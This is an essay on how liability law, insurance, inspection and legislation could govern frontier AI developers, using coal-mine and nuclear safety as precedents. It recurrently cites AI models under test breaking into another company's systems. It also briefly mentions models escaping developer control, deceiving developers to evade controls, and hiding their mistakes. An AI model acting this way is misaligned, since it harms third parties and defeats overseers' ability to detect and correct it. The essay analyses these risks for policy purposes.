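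Suppose a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. At $6.5 million a life, the loss would be $6.5 trillion, so the expected loss is $650 million a year. The company and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year would halve the risk of both the catastrophe and smaller accidents that would serve as warnings. It is worth taking because it prevents an expected loss of $325 million a year.

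| What the company pays for | Payment each time | Expected yearly bill | Yearly saving from the safety measure | Does it take the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe only | $50 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Near misses, 1,000 for each catastrophe | $6.5 billion | $650 million | $325 million | Yes |
| Near misses, 10 for each catastrophe | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | No |

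A court can divide the $6.5 trillion into payments the company can afford if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but with only ten, each payment would have to be $650 billion, far more than the company has. In this example, near misses must be at least 130 times as common as catastrophes for the company to pay the full cost. Weil uses the same ratios of 1,000 and ten, and accepts that his plan fails if near misses are rare. He suggests government approval of new models as a fallback.

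A court would also have to estimate the ratio with almost no data. If it assumed 100 near misses instead of 1,000, the damages would rise tenfold. The US Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be acceptable. If a near miss caused $1 million of damage, $6.5 billion would be 6,500 times the compensation.

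The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but courts can award the punitive damages he proposes only if a victim sues, and a company that has lost little may not bother. Large penalties would also give developers a reason to conceal near misses, as Massey concealed hazards at Upper Big Branch.

Lawmakers could change the liability rules directly. Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*). Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

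### Objections to strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove what caused the harm. This is fairly easy when a company has logs of its model breaking into a computer. It is much harder when a person talks to a chatbot for months and then commits a crime, because he might have done so anyway. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with long chains of causes, such as AI's effects on an election. Victims of coal smoke also had trouble proving what caused their harm.

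Weil thinks a court might hold the original developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, liable for harm done with a modified copy. But the developer cannot watch how people use the copies or withdraw them, so it can prevent the harm only by making the model safer before release or not releasing it. The person who removed the safeguards may be impossible to find or have no money. Weil accepts that if a release pushes rival companies to rush out unsafe models, people harmed by those models could not plausibly sue the company whose release prompted them.

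Users can sometimes prevent harm more cheaply than developers. A business that lets an AI agent make payments can require an employee to approve the large ones. If the developer has to pay for every mistake, the business has less reason to require that approval, just as compensation may have made miners less careful about roof props. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reviews research which finds that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less as models become more autonomous.

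Supervision is also cheaper for a developer than it was for a mine owner. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check for dangerous use automatically and cut off a careless customer, so it is reasonable to hold the developer liable even for some harm that users could prevent. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, because their developers cannot supervise their users.

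Strict liability might also stop useful models from reaching the public. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm. But developers and customers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose a model used in medical research is worth $10 billion to society, of which the developer and its customers receive $2 billion. If the expected harm is $5 billion, releasing the model would benefit society overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel it. Subsidies could correct this, though someone would have to estimate the benefits.

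Liability alone restrains small firms less than large ones, because a firm can't pay out more than it has. A firm with $10 million that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 billion loss creates an expected loss of $10 million, but expects to pay only $100,000 of it. Compulsory insurance would fix that, but full cover would cost at least $10 million a year, and the firm would probably close, which is the right outcome only if its model is worth less than the risk.

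### When developers are too optimistic

Even a company that can pay for every accident may take too many risks if it believes accidents are unlikely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build an economic model around this disagreement. Let u be a model's value to each user, after allowing for any harm to that user. Let H be the harm that each additional user is expected to cause each person, including the developer, and let N be the number of people other than the developer. Releasing the model benefits society if

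u ≥ (N + 1) × H, using society's estimate of H

A developer that has to pay for all the harm afterwards makes the same comparison, but with its own estimate of H. If its estimate is lower, the developer will release some models that society would reject.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion but might cause $100 billion of harm. Society puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, so it expects to lose $20 billion and would not release the model. The developer puts the chance at 5 per cent, so it expects to pay $5 billion for harm and make a profit of $5 billion. It releases the model, even though it intends to pay for any harm. A higher penalty would help, but to set it the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was.

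The regulator could instead charge the developer $20 billion before release, based on society's estimate. The developer would then cancel the model regardless of its own beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues find that an advance charge can lead to the right final decision on release, but not to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer overestimates the chance that a test will show its model is safe enough to sell, so it tests on too many people. Suppose a larger test costs $1 billion, including the advance charge for any harm, and success would allow a release worth $2 billion. A developer who expects an 80 per cent chance of success values the test at $1.6 billion and runs it, while a regulator who expects a 30 per cent chance values it at $600 million and would not.

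The regulator could correct the charge if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator decide twice. Before release, it either approves the model or limits how many people the developer can test it on. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. In their economic model, this gives the best outcome even if the developer could not pay for a disaster.

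That result assumes that the regulator acts on society's estimate of the risk and that this estimate is the right one to use. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that industry might capture the regulator. Their model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so a small test is fairly safe. The Hugging Face breach does not fit this assumption, because the models did their damage before OpenAI sold them to anyone. A regulator would have to control how a company runs its tests as well as how many people take part.

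### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance is another way to charge developers in advance. The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, so an optimistic developer cannot rely on its own estimate. Trout thinks this matters because the companies that most underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest and become the most successful, an example of what economists call the winner's curse.

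Trout bases his proposal on American nuclear liability law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if that runs out, all the owners contribute to a second fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for AI accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to insure against this liability, and nobody else would be liable to the victims.

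The limit makes the risk insurable, and Trout argues that it need not weaken the incentive to be careful. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a limit well above its wealth, backed by insurance, makes more money available than unlimited liability would. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly lead them to do less. But $200 billion would cover only 3 per cent of the loss if a million people died. Weil objects that a limit is better suited to a law meant to compensate victims than to one meant to prevent catastrophes.

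Making only the developer liable reduces litigation and makes insurance cheaper, but it also frees careless users from liability. The coal evidence on moral hazard, though weak, is a reason for caution. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule could make AI developers liable for poor safeguards without excusing everyone else.

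Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for insurers to set prices from past claims, so they study how accidents could happen and send engineers to inspect the plants. An industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. Trout expects AI insurers to behave much like nuclear insurers. Coal insurers, by contrast, did little to reward small firms for safety. Nuclear plants also had government inspectors, so their safety record does not show what insurers could do alone.

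AI may be harder to insure than nuclear power because so many businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims and will rarely have more than twenty. If all the businesses use one model and a single failure would hit every one of them, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. The average cost is $100 million either way, but the shared failure could bankrupt the insurer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest passing some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but let the insurer keep the investors' money after a disaster.

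Some insurers already sell cover for AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering some losses from chatbot errors. Both products are mainly for businesses that use AI, and neither comes close to the amounts in Trout's proposal. Other insurers are withdrawing, and since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI from general business liability cover. Tomei and colleagues are encouraged by cyberattack insurance, where insurers charge customers with poor security more or refuse to cover them. But a hacked business usually suffers much of the loss itself, so it has more reason to buy insurance than a developer whose model might harm strangers, unless the law requires the developer to buy it.

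### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay?

The coal cases suggest that liability works best when the liable company can prevent the harm cheaply and will still have money when it has to pay. AI harms vary a great deal on both counts.

| Harm | Who can prevent it cheaply? | Will that person or company be able to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems | The developer | Usually, if the damage is limited |
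| A business gives an AI agent too much freedom | Often the business | Depends on its size and insurance |
| Someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model | That person, or the developer before release | Often not |
| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness | The developer, at least in part | Probably, if the case ends while the company is solvent |
| An AI system kills a million people | The developer, if anyone knows how | No |

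Strict liability is easiest to defend for accidents during testing. The developer chooses the test and controls the equipment, while the company its model attacks may not know about the test. Moral hazard is a smaller worry than in coal mines, because firms such as Hugging Face already have strong reasons to protect their systems from ordinary criminals.

It is harder to ensure that a company will be able to pay for harms that take years to appear. Like the coal companies that left their black lung bills to the federal fund, an AI developer could go bankrupt after releasing a model but before its victims win in court. The government could require developers to deposit security in advance, as the 2024 black lung rule does for self-insured coal companies. Officials could estimate the cost of black lung claims from the number of miners and how many usually fall ill, but they have no comparable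 record for frontier AI.

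## Inspectors, lobbying and staff pressure in the AI industry

Federal mine inspectors can enter any American mine, read its records and order miners out of danger, but no American statute clearly gives anyone the same powers over a frontier AI developer. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and members of Congress have drafted three bills that would go further. The companies are lobbying over the rules, while some of their staff want the government to help slow AI development. These efforts may come too late if the first AI disaster is irreversible.

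### What outsiders can inspect

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A company that trains the largest models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

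CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is forming around published frameworks of this kind. Publication can change behaviour, as it seems to have done when mining companies had to include safety orders in their financial reports. But California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, so investors and customers cannot react to them.

European officials have more power. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The duties apply to models on the European market, so the office has little authority over models still being tested, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

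The American and British governments also have institutes that test models. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. An executive order in June 2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 but gave it no statutory power to demand a model.

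| Authority | What it can see | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents, the model itself and its source code | It can order a company to restrict or withdraw it |
| CAISI and the British institute | What companies agree to show | No |

The companies' promise to hire auditors comes from an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of that month each company should also have an internal team monitoring safety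 and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment there, randomly chosen factories were assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund and whose work was spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits are harder because there is no agreed measure of a model's danger comparable to a smokestack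 reading.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the main federal proposals, none of which has passed: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsor | Who evaluates models | Power over release |
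|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, as revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Company needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the company | Government can block a dangerous model |

FRONTIER began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated in June. That draft would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought the override made it worse than nothing. The version introduced in July narrowed the override to subjects such as auditing and incident reporting, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised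 bill leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 miners, would not have met the casualty threshold. A high threshold focuses regulators on the worst dangers, but it can leave out most of the harm, as the 1952 mine safety law did.

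MONITOR would require a license for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Bullock complains that the government has been using legally doubtful powers, designed for other purposes, without due process. A statute would at least give companies a procedure to rely on.

The SAFE AI draft, published on 2 December, comes closest to mine inspection. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. That would cover the period in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Breaking the rules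 would carry civil penalties, and states could set stricter ones (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Inspection looks feasible because there are so few frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five, whereas Britain's first underground mine inspectors had hundreds of collieries each. The paper suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, but warns that compulsory testing would only be as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. MSHA's inspectors at Upper Big Branch had trouble keeping up with Massey's arguments about ventilation, and an evaluator inside an AI company would face people who know far more about the model. The evaluator may also come to share the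 views of the engineers he works beside every day.

### What the companies have lobbied for

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million, though it also lobbies on many issues besides AI. The sums committed to elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants a single, light national framework to replace state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws. Hashim and colleagues expect the sums to be far larger in the 2028 election than in the 2026 midterms.

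Spending totals don't show what a company asked for, but other records sometimes do. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for the government to license powerful models. According to documents obtained by Time magazine, it had urged European officials the year before not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought heavy legal duties.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before it was signed into law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the industry objected, the governor negotiated changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban. Industry pressure may not fully explain the changes, because she may also have wanted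 to match California's law.

The clearest recent case is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

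In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of releasing it. The bill would also override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

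Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. Its head of federal affairs later said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim himself praises the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research. Involving a court is also reasonable, because an official who can stop a release alone can use that power to punish a company for its politics. But companies can gain a lot from a slow procedure, as coal owners did. Massey's appeals helped keep Upper Big Branch from being declared a mine with a pattern of violations. With AI, millions of people may have access to a model before a judge has heard the evidence.

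Companies can also shape rules without paying a lobbyist. In August 2026 the White House invited AI companies to review its new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). British mine owners had a similar opportunity in 1855, when their representatives outnumbered everyone else at the meeting that drafted the safety rules. Governments will find it hard to avoid consulting companies that have most of the expertise, but it matters who else takes part.

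### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because smaller rivals could not afford it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this kind of regulatory capture. He had an interest in the argument too, because Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules on release. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, also complained that the June draft would let those companies shape enforcement (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

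The argument is economically sound. If an audit costs $5 million whatever the company's size, it would cost 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. The June draft applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. At California's threshold of $500 million for its heavier duties, the same audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue.

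This also suggests exempting small companies in response. FRONTIER's sponsors say they did so by covering only developers that spend heavily on research (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). An exemption leaves a gap if a small company can build a dangerous model, or if a large one can move the work to a small affiliate. The exemption for small coal mines lasted until 1966, even though they were deadlier than large ones.

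So far the evidence fits the coal owners' defensive strategy better than an attempt to hurt small rivals. A company trying to burden its competitors would want a demanding law with wide coverage. Anthropic's draft required little of evaluators and made it hard to block a model, which helps every developer. A law passed for selfish reasons may still be worth having, as the end of the small-mine exemption probably was, so the sponsors' motives matter less than what an inspector could do under the bill.

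### What AI staff can do

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to the statement, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and build their successors. The SAFE AI draft goes further by allowing limits on the pace of AI development.

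Signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than striking. In 1969 West Virginia's miners stopped work for about three weeks, until they had a black lung law. The AI staff who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter kept building the systems they were worried about. When the chief executive has also signed, the letter puts pressure on the government and rival companies rather than on the employer.

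AI staff have occasionally forced their employers to act. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, and no law or union contract prevented this.

AI staff took their most powerful action so far in support of a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company without them is worth little. Miners were much easier to replace, and owners often brought in strikebreakers. AI staff therefore have more bargaining power per person than miners ever did, but they have mostly not used it to demand safety rules.

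Part of the reason may be that many AI staff own shares in their companies. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a safety delay lowers the company's value by 5 per cent, and gains financially from caution only when an accident would have cost the company more than the delay. That employee's financial interest is closer to a mine owner's than to a miner's. If the law doesn't make the company pay for the harm an accident does to outsiders, that cost doesn't reduce the value of the employee's shares either. A miner who got the roof propped was also protecting his own life. AI staff would be harmed by a worldwide catastrophe, and some openly say they fear one, but they would seldom be among the victims of a smaller accident such as the breach at Hugging Face.

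Companies can also use employees' shares to discourage criticism. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against retaliation covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not be protected, whereas the Mine Act protects any miner. The June federal draft also contained whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

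Unions are rare in the AI industry. The Alphabet Workers Union, formed in 2021, represents a small minority of workers at Google's parent company and has no contract covering the workforce. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, largely because they objected to military work. A union could do what the mine safety committees did, by carrying out its own checks and backing members who refuse dangerous work, but none has that role in an AI company yet.

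Staff who lose confidence in their employer often resign. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, left in 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to products. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, advised others to do the same. The website Transformer summarised his message in the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". A resignation can warn the public and deprive the company of talent, but it also removes someone who might have noticed the next problem. Kroll and colleagues argue that safe organisations need habitual sceptics, whom they call curmudgeons, and have to reward them for staying.

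### When the first disaster might be the last

Coal laws usually followed deaths, as they did after the Hartley and Farmington disasters, but there were still thousands of other mines to make safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that humanity does not survive. An AI system that permanently escaped control, or helped someone release an engineered disease, could be such a disaster. For risks like these, coal's pattern of regulating after deaths would be a poor guide.

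AI may also develop too fast for a legislature such as Congress, which took decades to limit coal dust. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Congress for turning the June draft into the FRONTIER Act in only seven weeks, but the bill introduced in July was still listed as pending in committee. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if it became law in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help in 2027, Hashim reports. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, which would give some protection if officials recognised the emergency.

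Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread more slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes what a model can do in a laboratory from what businesses and governments let it do. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI spreads at a similar pace, accidents will appear in ordinary use while they are still small, and lawmakers will have time to respond. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety methods, and they dismiss questions about hypothetical future systems as a distraction.

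The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but weaker for harms that start in the laboratory. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face during a test, before any business had redesigned anything around them. Waiting for ordinary accidents is also reasonable only if they happen before a catastrophic one.

How likely that is can be worked out roughly. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are k near misses, and that they arrive in random order. The chance that at least n near misses come before the first catastrophe is

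(k ÷ (k + 1))^n

| Near misses for each catastrophe (k) | Chance that one comes first | Chance that ten come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

With ten near misses for every catastrophe, a legislature that acts after the first near miss will probably be in time, but probably not if it waits for ten. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and the number of visible near misses per catastrophe could fall as models become more capable, because a model that can hide its mistakes will produce fewer visible ones.

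### Using near misses instead of disasters

A near miss helps only if people record it and act on the record. Kroll and colleagues describe how operators and regulators discounted early accidents with the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. When a system keeps working despite a fault, the fault can come to seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. The 684 violations at Upper Big Branch were similar warnings.

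AI laws differ on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, but also include cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The June federal draft did not require actual harm, so it would have covered more near misses, but it left out deception. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might fall outside the state definitions unless the models had deceived their developer. The best definition would include deception and not require actual harm. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies preserve technical records of an incident so investigators could work out what went wrong (Office of Rep. Lieu).

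Companies have good reasons to keep near misses to themselves, a problem aviation has partly solved. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Regulators learn about dangers they would otherwise miss, but some careless people go unpunished. A company that knew its test was unsafe should not be able to gain immunity by filing a report.

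The alternative is to make hiding a near miss cost more than reporting it. Suppose that reporting one would cost a developer $100 million in delays and lost customers, and that a hidden one has a 10 per cent chance of coming out. Hiding it saves the company money unless discovery would cost more than $1 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would contribute almost nothing towards that amount. If protecting whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the threshold would fall to $200 million. That protection would do as much as raising the penalty fivefold, and it would also work against a company that had no money left to pay a fine.
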